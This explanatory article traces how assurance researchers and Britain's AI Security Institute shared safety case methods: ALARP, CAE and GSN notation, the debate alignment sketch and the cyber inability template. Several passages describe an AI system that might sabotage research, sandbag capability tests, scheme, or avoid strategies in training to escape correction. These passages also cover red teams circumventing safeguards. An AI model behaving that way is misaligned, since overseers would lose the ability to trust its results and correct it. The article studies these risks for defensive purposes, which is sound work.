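# Collaboration between safety-critical assurance researchers and frontier AI safety institutes

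## The two communities and what a safety case is

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by test results and other evidence, for treating a system as safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. British operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms write safety cases for their regulators, and defence contractors write them for the Ministry of Defence. Assurance researchers, who study how to justify confidence in critical systems such as aircraft, reactors or autonomous vehicles, have spent decades refining the method. Since 2023, AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and research the most capable AI models, have also taken it up. The two groups now share a vocabulary, but whether they work together varies a good deal from one occasion to the next.

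### Who they are

The assurance community is small, and the same few institutions recur in it. At the University of York, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy develops methods for showing that robots, autonomous vehicles and AI are safe in settings such as shipping, transport and health care. Lloyd's Register Foundation, the charity that backs the centre, describes it in *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* as a £10 million partnership with the university, directed by York professor John McDermid. Adelard, a London consultancy, builds and reviews safety cases for industrial clients and sells software for drawing them. City St George's, University of London, has a long-standing research group on software reliability, and Robin Bloomfield has worked both there and at Adelard. SRI International, a non-profit research institute in California, is part of this community mainly through the computer scientist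 John Rushby, Bloomfield's co-author on Assurance 2.0, a stricter method for building and challenging safety cases. These institutions supply methods and people to organisations that have to persuade a regulator or a customer, but they don't license anything themselves.

The institutes are much younger. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The United States also announced an institute in November 2023, and Japan and Singapore followed in 2024. AISI works on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. It tests these models for dangerous abilities and researches ways to make them safe. The government gave it no power to license models, so it began without a regulator's power to refuse, which gives a nuclear safety case its force.

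### What the definition requires

Both communities start from the same definition of a safety case. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as an argument with a clear structure and a body of evidence behind it. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", and its conclusion must be that the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". The ministry keeps that wording in its current guidance for equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), and AISI quoted it in 2024 when it set out its plans.

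Several duties follow from the definition. The contractor must supply test results and also argue that they are sufficient. Anyone who wants to apply the conclusion to a new use or a new place must argue it again. The Ministry of Defence also expects the case to be through-life, covering the system from concept to disposal. The contractor maintains it as the system changes, and if data from service might refute the argument, the contractor must find out whether they do. The document a manager receives is strictly a "safety case report", a summary of the case at one moment.

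"Safe" also has a technical meaning, which depends on two simpler terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Boiling water in a kettle is a hazard regardless of any precautions, and the risk depends on how often kettles tip over and how badly the water scalds people when they do.

British law requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), not zero. The test goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment about a coal mine. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains it to inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"*. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a safety measure if the benefit exceeds the cost. Under ALARP, it must adopt the measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than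 it gains. For example, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not. HSE gives no formula for cases between these extremes, but it allows greater disproportion when the initial risk is higher.

Under the defence standard, passing this test is necessary for safety but not always sufficient. The ministry also classifies risks as broadly acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If a risk is still unacceptable after a contractor has done everything reasonable, the contractor must agree with the ministry on what to do.

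ALARP is awkward to apply when the harm has no obvious upper limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), by York researchers looking at frontier AI from the assurance side, observes that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity term in the risk would seem to be infinite. The paper proposes ALARP as a way to ease this problem. It is hard to see how ALARP could do so alone, because no cost is grossly disproportionate to reducing the risk of an infinite harm. Somebody first has to put a finite value on the catastrophe.

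### A kettle in two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as well as writing it out, because gaps are easier to spot in a diagram. The two dominant notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Adelard developed CAE, which links each claim to its evidence through a stated argument. GSN, which came out of York, breaks a safety goal into subgoals until each is small enough to support with evidence. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

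The table shows how both work by following one branch of the safety case for an imaginary electric kettle, from the top claim down to a test report.

| Content of the case | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| This kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen | Top claim | Top goal |
| Earthed socket, adult users, water only | Wording of the claim | Context |
| The kettle is safe if its makers have controlled every hazard they identified: electric shock, scalding, and fire after boiling dry | Argument | Strategy |
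| A kettle left switched on with no water in it does not start a fire | Subclaim | Subgoal |
| Either of two independent cut-outs stops the heating before the base can ignite, and the test made each one work alone | Argument | Strategy, or nothing |
| Report of a test on 50 empty kettles, with one cut-out disabled each time | Evidence | Solution |

Each row of the table gives a reason to believe the row above it. A complete case would have similar branches for shock and scalding, and a reviewer could challenge any part of it. For example, the reviewer might object that the list of hazards leaves out a child pulling on the cord. The makers could reply that the context specifies adult users, and the reviewer would then question whether it is realistic to assume a home kitchen without children.

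Authors are most tempted to skip the fifth row. Suppose all 50 kettles were new. Limescale builds up over the years and might stop a cut-out from sensing the heat, so the test report, though accurate, does not support the claim about kettles in people's homes. In CAE the author has to write an argument between the subclaim and the report, and is likely to notice the problem while writing it. In GSN the strategy is optional, as Adelard explains in its guide to the notation, and an author may leave it out where readers will follow the step without help. Feakins and colleagues consider the explanation that joins evidence to claim a core part of any such notation, and they object when frontier AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim.

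### From reactors to oil platforms

The nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases. Historians usually date this to 1965, the year of the Nuclear Installations Act. The Act requires a plant to hold a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions requires an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Chemical plants were next. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and a chemical accident followed at Seveso in Italy in 1976. From 1984, British manufacturers that handled dangerous substances had to submit written safety reports.

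The method became general because of the fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by Occidental, which killed 167 men on 6 July 1988. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry. Presenting the findings in November 1990, the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that officials had inspected the platform regularly, found deficiencies and prosecuted Occidental over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen thought the officials had paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. He recommended that each operator be required to assess its own installation and present the result as a safety case for the regulator to review. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations, and regulations followed in 1992.

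The change was partly one of regulatory philosophy. Under prescriptive rules a company counts as safe once it has done what the rules list, whereas under goal-based rules the regulator sets a goal and the company must show, by whatever means suit its technology, that it has met it. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) reviewed six British industries (automotive, civil aviation, defence, nuclear, petrochemical and railways) and found that adoption was driven by notorious accidents and by technical and organisational change too fast for prescriptive rules to be kept up to date. In 1996 the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment.

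Supporters say that most of the benefit comes from preparing the case. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official in the Australian government, gives the example of a 1970s oil platform whose operator, while writing its safety case, discovered long stretches of pressure-relief pipework with no emergency shutdown valves and spent about £6 million fixing the problem. This is a good example, but it is only an anecdote, and Wilkinson is an advocate of safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who also favour the method, acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that there is little empirical evidence that it works, although most practitioners believe it does.

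In one notorious failure, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the air force had outsourced the case to the manufacturers, that hardly anyone at the aircraft's home base knew it existed, and that 40 per cent of the risks, including the fatal one, had never been properly closed off. He called the result "paper safety". He also warned that GSN can become self-fulfilling, because the author sets out to show that the equipment is safe and then looks for support. He still wanted to keep safety cases, but shorter, written in-house and renamed "risk cases".

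### Why frontier AI developers became interested

AI developers turned to safety cases when they began to plan for models they did not yet know how to make safe. In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a policy for managing severe risks across all its models. Its outline of the rules for a future, much more capable tier of model included "affirmative cases" for safety. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 used the term itself, calling for a "safety case with red team validation" at one of its levels of protection. A red team is a group of testers who try to break the safeguards.

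In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors published *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, which gave the idea most of its early structure. They sort the possible arguments into four types. A developer might argue that its system cannot cause a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or, for systems far beyond human ability, that credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is now generally called an inability argument. The paper concentrates on the decision to deploy a system, a narrower task than the one the Ministry of Defence gives its contractors.

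Governments had their own reason to take up safety cases. AISI argued in 2024 that capability tests were enough for the models of the day, because those models lacked the most dangerous capabilities, but that more capable models might need other kinds of argument and evidence. Developers were also taking different approaches to safety, and a safety case lets each argue from its own methods. Similar reasoning had led older industries away from prescriptive rules. AISI acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for the models it was worried about. It made safety cases a research programme and proposed starting with sketches, which are outlines that rest on assumptions about evidence not yet available.

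By October 2024, according to Buhl and colleagues, sixteen companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and four had done so. A framework applies to all of a company's models and might say that the company will add safeguards once a model crosses a capability threshold, whereas a safety case concerns one system and has to show why staying below the threshold makes that system safe enough. As an example only, Buhl and colleagues set the limit on risk at a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No test of a language model comes close to measuring a probability that small.

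### What counts as collaboration

All this borrowing happened largely through reading. Clymer and his co-authors took their account of safety cases in six British industries from Sujan and colleagues, two of whom, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly, were at York. This required nothing from York, and citation alone is not collaboration, because the person cited has no chance to correct a misreading. Habli later co-wrote *Clear, Compelling Arguments* with two others. It reports that every frontier AI safety case paper in its survey draws on the safety-critical literature in some way, but criticizes the field for drifting far from the methods it borrowed.

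Collaboration, then, means that people on both sides took part, and it can take six forms:

- Employing: one side puts a specialist from the other on its staff.
- Funding: one side pays for the other's research through a grant or contract.
- Inviting: one side asks the other to speak at or attend its meetings.
- Advising: a specialist gives guidance while the work is under way.
- Co-writing: people from both sides sign the same paper.
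- Reviewing: one side examines the other's draft or finished work and gives its authors an assessment.

These forms of collaboration differ in how much they can change. A colleague or co-author can stop a bad argument before it is published, whereas a guest at a workshop may have no effect. A grant shows that an institute valued the research, but the institute may not use the results. A reviewer's comments can change a draft, but comments on a published paper can only influence the next one.

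McDermid reviewed *Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks*, a discussion paper that the British government published in October 2023, shortly before it founded AISI. Lloyd's Register Foundation lists the review among the ways York's experts have influenced AI policy, but doesn't name anything in the paper that changed because of it.

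## How Britain's AI institute built and staffed its safety case work

On 23 August 2024, AISI announced a safety case programme in a blog post, *Safety cases at AISI*. AISI said it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any yet built, as well as testing existing models. The sketches would focus on autonomy and on loss of control, where people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down.

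AISI wanted to be a hub for this research. Its staff would write their own sketches, advise and bring together the companies, charities and laboratories writing others, and look for weaknesses in the results. This checking resembles a regulator's review of a safety case, but AISI called it informal, and developers did not have to submit anything or act on the findings.

### The first partners

By the time of the announcement, AISI had started work with two unnamed AI developers and four other organisations. Apollo Research, which studies scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend), was working with AISI on tests of a model's internal workings. Redwood Research was contributing to work on AI control, which covers measures that would prevent harm even from an uncooperative model. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, was looking at the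 kinds of evidence a safety case might use. An unnamed fourth organisation was working on automated AI safety.

None of the three named organisations comes from the assurance community. AISI mentions that community only at the end of the same paragraph, where it says it is "talking with a variety of researchers in system safety" and in neighbouring fields such as forecasting. It doesn't name the researchers or mention any joint work. AISI's later papers don't show that these conversations led to advice or a joint paper.

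AISI had a reason to look first among AI researchers. Every known method for making a very capable model safe depended on unsolved scientific questions, and researchers disagreed about basic matters, such as whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures and whether people could supervise a superhuman system with help from other AI models. AISI thought CAE and GSN were useful for laying out incomplete arguments, but it was unsure how much structure an AI safety case should have and expected "most crucial details" to depend on scientific debate about experiments.

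If that is right, the scarce skill is designing and judging experiments, and machine-learning researchers have more of it than reactor engineers do. An assurance researcher might answer that the kettle test was a good experiment, and that the mistake was inferring the claim from it. The assurance community trains people to spot that kind of mistake.

A small error in the post weakly suggests that nobody from that community checked it. Engineers of self-driving cars call the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work its "operational design domain", but AISI wrote "Observational Design Domains". A specialist reading the draft would probably have corrected this.

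AISI also had to choose between sketches and templates, which are reusable argument structures that a developer fills in for its own system. Templates came from assurance research, where Robin Bloomfield and four co-authors had published a set for autonomous systems in 2021. AISI preferred to begin with sketches and guess the missing details, reasoning that readers can find holes more easily in a specific argument than in a general one. However, a sketch full of guesses applies to fewer systems. AISI expected to need both, and in November 2024 it published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities.

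### Whom AISI set out to hire

The August post ended by inviting applications. AISI said it would start by recruiting machine-learning research scientists and would also build expertise in the "sociotechnical" side of safety cases, without saying when.

Its advert for the first of these jobs closed on 29 September 2024. The surviving copy is on Jobijoba, a commercial site that gathers adverts from elsewhere. Two web searches found no official original, and the government page *Jobs at the AI Safety Institute* now only directs readers to the institute's website. The copy is consistent with the August post, which announced the same kind of vacancy.

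According to the advert, the recruit would work with Geoffrey Irving, the research director who led the safety case workstream. In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving describes ten years in machine learning, including leading one team at OpenAI and another at DeepMind. The recruit might try to write a comprehensive safety case for a single hazard from test results, or develop new technical methods. The job also included joint research with companies and academics, and organising workshops. Pay ranged from £65,000 to £145,000.

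AISI listed eight areas in which it would assess candidates:

- research science
- knowledge of how frontier models are built
- knowledge of how frontier models are trained
- knowledge of AI safety research
- written communication
- spoken communication
- knowledge of safety cases or safety systems
- choice of research problems

A machine-learning scientist who had never seen a safety case could do well on seven of the eight items, compared with five at most for a nuclear safety engineer who had never worked with a language model. AISI didn't publish how much each item counted, so it might have valued the safety case item highly, and it listed safety cases again among the specialisms that could help a candidate. But the description of a suitable applicant points towards machine learning. It includes a comprehensive understanding of large language models, preferably with some experience of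 training them, and gives papers at the main machine-learning conferences as an example of research experience. It doesn't mention experience in aviation, nuclear power or any other industry that uses safety cases.

### Whether any assurance specialist joined

Two web searches found no assurance specialist whom AISI employed, contracted or took on secondment for this work. No named author on AISI's main safety case publications, and none of the six leaders AISI listed in March 2025, is known to have come from York, Adelard, City St George's or SRI.

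There is no sign of such a move on the assurance side either. The 2025 announcements on the York centre's news page cover a new research associate, new funding and a conference, but no post or secondment at AISI. People in this field do move between institutions, though. According to the University of York's *our team* page, Simon Burton, its professor of systems safety, spent decades managing industrial research and development, including at Mercedes and Bosch.

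Adelard has close ties with other parts of government. *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (Stroud, 2026), a presentation to an engineering working group, lists guidance for the government and the nuclear industry that appeared between 2021 and 2026. Alongside this guidance, it names the National Cyber Security Centre, the National Protective Security Authority, the nuclear industry's forum CINIF and the Office for Nuclear Regulation, but not AISI. The most recent item, from April 2026, is about assuring systems that use AI and machine learning.

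None of this rules out a smaller role. The searches did not cover government contract registers, replies to freedom of information requests or parliamentary records. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, mentions secondments and consulting contracts, so a specialist could have advised the institute for a few months without appearing in the sources searched. The searches would be less likely to miss someone central to the programme, because AISI published a good deal and named its authors.

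### What the programme took from safety engineering

*Safety cases for frontier AI*, published in October 2024, gave the most detailed account of what frontier AI could learn from older industries. Marie Buhl wrote it with four colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of AISI's partners. By February 2025 Buhl, the lead author, was writing for AISI. Benjamin Hilton, another of AISI's safety case authors, had commented on the paper. The acknowledgements list 22 people, none of them a known assurance researcher, so Buhl and her colleagues seem to have learned from safety engineering mainly by reading.

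They divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, citing a 2017 handbook chapter by York's Tim Kelly for the first three. Their "scope" adapts Kelly's "context", the item that limited the kettle's safety case to adults in a home kitchen. European railways supplied three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: estimating it directly, comparing the system with another one, or following recognised guidelines. The idea of a comparative objective, such as being at least as safe as a human driver, came from self-driving cars.

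They also adopted the through-life principle. In their worked example, the developer allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the case expires and the developer has to write a new one. They recommend that developers start the case while designing the system, and note that nuclear regulators often comment on early drafts.

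Their most emphasized lesson is that errors and confirmation bias can badly distort a safety case unless a capable body reviews it, for which they cite Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod among other sources. They want different people to write the case, review it and make the decision. An outside group might also write an opposing "risk case" explaining why the system could be dangerous. Because few people yet know how to review safety cases for frontier AI, they suggest that provisional bodies start by giving advice and gain the power to decide later.

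Some of the borrowed method fits general-purpose AI badly. The defence standard refers to a "given application", but a company may release a general-purpose model to anyone with an internet connection for almost any purpose. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody can assess every scenario individually. They suggest that developers may have to argue for the safety of particular applications instead of a general release. That would bring the method closer to its original use but restrict the product companies want to sell.

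AISI's own paper on method, *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), appeared in February 2025. It argues that safety cases can help developers keep their public commitments about frontier AI and demonstrate safety to the people who make decisions about a model. The accompanying blog post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, gives examples. A company could write a safety case to check a forthcoming model against its safety framework, then ask outsiders to attack the argument. Engineers could consult an evolving case when deciding whether to train a model to refuse requests about stealing from a bank. If somebody posted a jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) on social media, the response team could check whether the case had allowed for it and whether the safeguards still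 sufficed. This last use is close to the through-life duty that the Ministry of Defence places on its contractors.

In the process they recommend, a writer submits the case to a red team, which either returns it with comments or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back. The sequence is similar to the one for North Sea platforms, but it doesn't require a regulator. AISI thought safety cases were, for the time being, most useful for decisions inside companies, so both the red team and the decision-maker could work for the developer.

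The authors list four open problems of method that still stand in the way of a full safety case:

- how to word the top claim
- which notation works best for frontier AI
- how to measure confidence in an argument
- how far arguments and test results carry over from one system or situation to another

Assurance researchers had worked on all four problems. ALARP and its companion risk categories are one proposal for what the top claim should be, and CAE and GSN are rival notations. In 2011 York's Ibrahim Habli co-wrote a paper on measuring confidence in safety cases, which Buhl and colleagues cited in October 2024. Safety cases name their environment because of the carry-over problem. None of this work settles the questions for AI, and assurance researchers still disagree about some of them in their own industries, especially confidence. But these were the problems where an assurance colleague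 could help AISI most.

The technical questions on AISI's list include how far a developer can rely on tests of a model's abilities, whether the testers have drawn out everything the model can do, and whether a future model might "sandbag", or deliberately perform badly to look harmless. Assurance researchers have long experience with tests that give misleading results, but very little with test subjects that might mislead on purpose, so AISI's preference for machine-learning scientists is easier to defend on these questions.

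AISI helped spread the older definition. In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which quotes the Ministry of Defence's wording and cites both the standard and Irving's August 2024 post. It then applies the definition to AI misuse, using the argument types that Clymer and three co-authors had set out.

### Two sketches from 2025

In May 2025 four AISI staff addressed the hardest kind of safety argument, that a system capable of serious harm will not choose to cause it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. The developer trains the system through debates, in which one AI model scrutinises another's answer and a human judge decides who is right. The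 safety case then needs four claims: that the system has become good at debating, that good debaters are mostly honest, that the system will stay honest in use because training continues, and that the setting where it is used can tolerate the remaining mistakes. Buhl also listed an affiliation with the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Pfau listed one with New York University.

The authors drew the debate sketch in CAE, following a 2014 paper by Bloomfield and Kateryna Netkachova, and wrote out the argument steps. They also marked defeaters, recorded doubts that the developer must refute or accept as remaining risk. One is that continued training might make the system more capable, so that it could sabotage research with fewer bad actions than the safety case assumes. The biggest gap is in the first claim. A system might avoid trying certain strategies in training so that the developer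 never reinforces them, and the authors do not know how to rule this out. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

The other sketch, also from May 2025, is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It assumes that a model could help a novice cause large-scale harm, which rules out an inability argument. A red team measures how long it takes to get round the safeguards. The developer then estimates, partly from expert judgement, how many novices would put in that much time and how often they would succeed, and compares the resulting risk with a threshold set beforehand. Testing continues after release, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous rise in risk within a fixed period (one month, as a placeholder). This is closer than most AI safety cases to the document that defence contractors maintain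 throughout a system's life. Three of the paper's six authors, Robert Kirk, Kimberly Mai and Xander Davies, were at AISI. Clymer was at Redwood Research, Jonah Weinbaum at the research training programme MATS and Selena Zhang at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

York researchers have since criticised the way AI safety researchers use safety cases, but no one from York took part in writing either sketch.

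### Where the programme went

AISI never seems to have announced an end to its safety case programme, but the evidence suggests that the work dispersed into other teams. In December 2025 the safety cases section of its blog still held only three posts, the last dated 10 February. The research continued after that, and both sketches came out in May. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues report that writing the debate sketch gave them the basis for the alignment section of AISI's research agenda, which lists the gaps in the safety case as problems to work on. Pfau also argued for organising research this way in a talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*.

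By early 2026 Hilton was recruiting for a new team, with Irving as its adviser, that would model how AI agents could cause harm and look for practical remedies. The advert, AISI's *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, lists the debate sketch and the cyber template among related previous publications. It is also more open to assurance specialists than the 2024 advert. Candidates could have experience writing threat models, risk analyses or safety cases in AI safety, cybersecurity, national security "or another domain", which would include nuclear power or aviation. They were still expected to know either cybersecurity or the AI alignment literature in depth, so a career in nuclear safety would help with only some of the criteria.

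A second AISI advert, *Control Red Team*, which closed on 30 September 2026, places the safety case work more clearly in the past. It describes a team that grew out of the institute's "previous research into control evaluations and safety cases". The phrase could refer only to the team members' earlier work, and AISI returned to safety evidence in a statement the following month. Still, the advert does not ask for experience with safety cases. It does require the ability to understand and criticise "how an experiment does and does not support a safety claim", which fairly describes the purpose of the argument step in CAE. By November 2026, AISI's careers page listed Irving, who had led the programme from the start, as the institute's former chief scientist.

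## The cyber inability template and an attempt to measure confidence in it

AISI's cyber template is a reusable argument that a model is too weak at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose an inability argument because it is the simplest kind, and cyber misuse because researchers already understood that danger fairly well. They called the template a proof of concept and said some of its claims might turn out to be false.

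Three of the seven authors (Arthur Goemans, Marie Buhl and Jonas Schuett) worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and the other four (Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving) worked at AISI. None of the seven is a known assurance researcher, but Robin Bloomfield is one of 23 people thanked in the acknowledgements for feedback and input. He may have been among the unnamed system safety researchers AISI said it was talking to that August. The paper doesn't say what he advised or whether his advice led to any changes.

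His published work had a clearer effect. The authors say that the templates he and others wrote for autonomous vehicles influenced the structure of their own, and they took their types of argument step from his 2014 paper with Kateryna Netkachova. They also thought the wider safety case literature offered only a foundation, and that much of it might not transfer to frontier AI.

### The argument from top to bottom

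The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The authors did not quantify "unacceptable" because they thought nobody could yet reliably connect test results to a numerical limit. In a complete safety case, this claim would be one branch alongside others for loss of control and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer would also have to argue that these risks, each acceptable alone, were acceptable together.

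The template then divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which use methods nobody has seen. A developer can test whether a system helps with conventional attacks but can't test for unknown methods, so claim C2.2, which covers novel attacks, relies on watching for them after release.

For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models, each of which names an attacker, a way of causing harm and a target. In the example the paper follows, the system helps a "technical non-expert" find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. This attacker might be a data analyst with several weeks to spare and up to $1,000 to spend. The next of the seven attacker levels is a "cybersecurity apprentice" with one to three years of professional experience, and the highest is a well-resourced state. The system gives "uplift" if it lets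 an attacker perform above their own level.

Under the template, the developer has to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that a system that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This saves a lot of work, but it assumes that tasks people find hard are also hard for AI, which isn't always true. The template also lists as a defeater that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer's list may have gaps that only a national cybersecurity agency could fill.

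Nobody can let a model loose on a real power station to see what happens, so the developer uses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant proves success by retrieving a piece of text hidden in a practice system. One set of exercises covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. Two further claims have to hold before the results mean anything:

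- The exercises resemble the real work closely enough that a system that fails them would also fail to help a real attacker.
- The pass mark is in the right place, which the developer can check by measuring how non-experts and apprentices score with only an internet search to help them.

Both claims are open to doubt. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals. Evaluators under commercial pressure might pick exercises the system happens to fail. A total score can also hide one dangerous skill among many weak ones. The paper suggests outside review of the choice of tasks.

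The lowest level of the argument consists of tests of the system. The tests can be automated, a person can guide the system through them, or the developer can run a randomised trial of how much the system helps people. In the worked example, the lowest claim is that the system did not score above the apprentice's baseline. The evidence is the test result, checked by a second reviewer.

A low score is reassuring only if the evaluators brought out the system's full ability. They might have tried too little, so the template calls for adding tools, improving the prompts and training the system further until the gains level off. A state with private data might still get better results, so the authors propose setting the pass mark cautiously. The system might also have sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed. The authors thought 2024 models were very unlikely to be capable of this, and they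 proposed further training on examples of success as a check.

From the bottom up, the argument is that the system scored poorly on a fair test, so it can't do the proxy tasks and therefore can't raise a non-expert to a higher level. If the same is true of the other easy risk models, the system poses no unacceptable risk from conventional attacks, and C2.2 covers the rest.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) observed in a post about its paper *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* that people make an inability argument implicitly whenever they cite capability tests to show that a system is safe. Writing the argument out makes disagreements easier to find. AISI considered the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but said confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the danger threshold, because small errors in the tests or the threshold then matter more.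 A full safety case would also need arguments about the developer's safety culture and staff training.

### The gap beneath C2.2

C2.2 is the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. The template supports it with evidence that the developer monitors for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case when one appears, and has an emergency procedure for taking the system offline. The template also lists two defeaters: harm might come faster than the monitoring can catch it, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

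C2.2 is the example that Feakins and colleagues give when they object to safety cases that attach evidence directly to a claim.

A direct link from evidence to claim is harmless when the claim only reports the evidence, such as a test score below the baseline. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful", and require an argument to get from one to the other. C2.2 goes straight from three procedures to the absence of risk. Even if all three procedures exist and work as written, a new kind of attack could do its damage on the first day, before anyone noticed it. The evidence supports at most a claim that the harm would be limited, and writing the missing argument would probably have revealed this.

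The gap also hides a change in the type of argument. The rest of the template is meant to show that the system can't do harm, but this branch depends on the developer's ability to notice harm and stop it. A reviewer should therefore ask different questions about this branch, mostly about people and procedures.

Goemans and colleagues do discuss each piece of evidence in their text, and the two defeaters show that they knew where the branch was weak. But a reviewer working from the diagram would see the defeaters without the reasoning they are meant to challenge. The acknowledgements don't show whether Bloomfield raised this point.

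### Filling the gap

Another group had already written the missing argument when York published its objection. Goemans and colleagues had listed a further limitation, which was that their claims could only be true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident in some than in others. They suggested giving each claim a probability and carrying these probabilities up to the top of the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on C2.2 in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025).

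The six authors worked through the AI Governance Taskforce, a research programme run by Arcadia Impact. Buhl helped plan the project, guided it throughout and commented in detail on the paper. Hilton, Bloomfield and John Rushby also reviewed it. People from both AISI's programme and the assurance community therefore reviewed the paper, though neither group wrote it.

The authors used Assurance 2.0, partly because Bloomfield and Rushby had described it recently and in detail. To apply it, they had to add an argument under C2.2 and invent its details. In their version, the developer can detect a novel attack and take the system offline within seven days, and the attack would cause no more than $1 billion of harm in that time. They allowed one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the system.

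These figures add up to seven only if each step begins as soon as the last one ends. The paper states this assumption as a separate claim, so a reviewer can ask whether it holds over a bank holiday weekend. The paper also records two defeaters: some past attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, and staff may not follow a shutdown procedure when under pressure to keep a system running.

Barrett and colleagues don't present this as a strong argument, and they point out that it counts only financial harm. Writing the argument down makes another weakness easy to spot. The evidence for the $1 billion limit is that no past novel attack cost more than that in the seven days after its detection. But the developer's seven days include the time before detection, so losses from an attack that nobody has noticed would be missing from the evidence.

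Rebuilding the branch also exposed a problem that better drafting can't fix. Assurance 2.0 lets a developer accept a remaining doubt only after assessing the risk it carries. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can foresee novel attacks, but this also means nobody can say how much harm an attack would do if monitoring missed it. The authors expect this problem to recur with other frontier AI risks. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to withstand unforeseen attacks.

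### Why confidence shrinks

Confidence here means the probability that a claim is true, given the argument for it. It is different from any probability stated in the claim. For example, an engineer might be 95% confident that the chance of an accident is below one in a million.

If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

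Claims in a safety case are often not independent, because the same team, budget or mistaken assumption may lie behind several of them. Adding up the doubts about each claim still gives a minimum for the chance that all of them are true. Each of the ten claims has a 5% chance of being false, so the chance that at least one is false is at most 50%, and the chance that all are true is at least 50%.

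To see why, it helps to picture 100 equally likely situations, with each of the ten claims false in five of them. If no two claims fail in the same situation, 50 situations contain a failure. If all ten fail in the same five situations, the other 95 contain none. A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims are related can say only that confidence in the whole lies between 50% and 95%.

In general, for *n* claims each held with confidence *p*, multiplying the confidences gives *pⁿ*, and adding the doubts gives a minimum of 1 − *n*(1 − *p*), or zero if that is negative. The table shows how both fall as *n* grows when *p* is 95%.

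| Claims that must all be true | Confidence in all of them, if independent | Guaranteed minimum, however they are related | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 85% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 70% | 65% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 99.5% |
| 50 | 8% | 0% | 99.9% |

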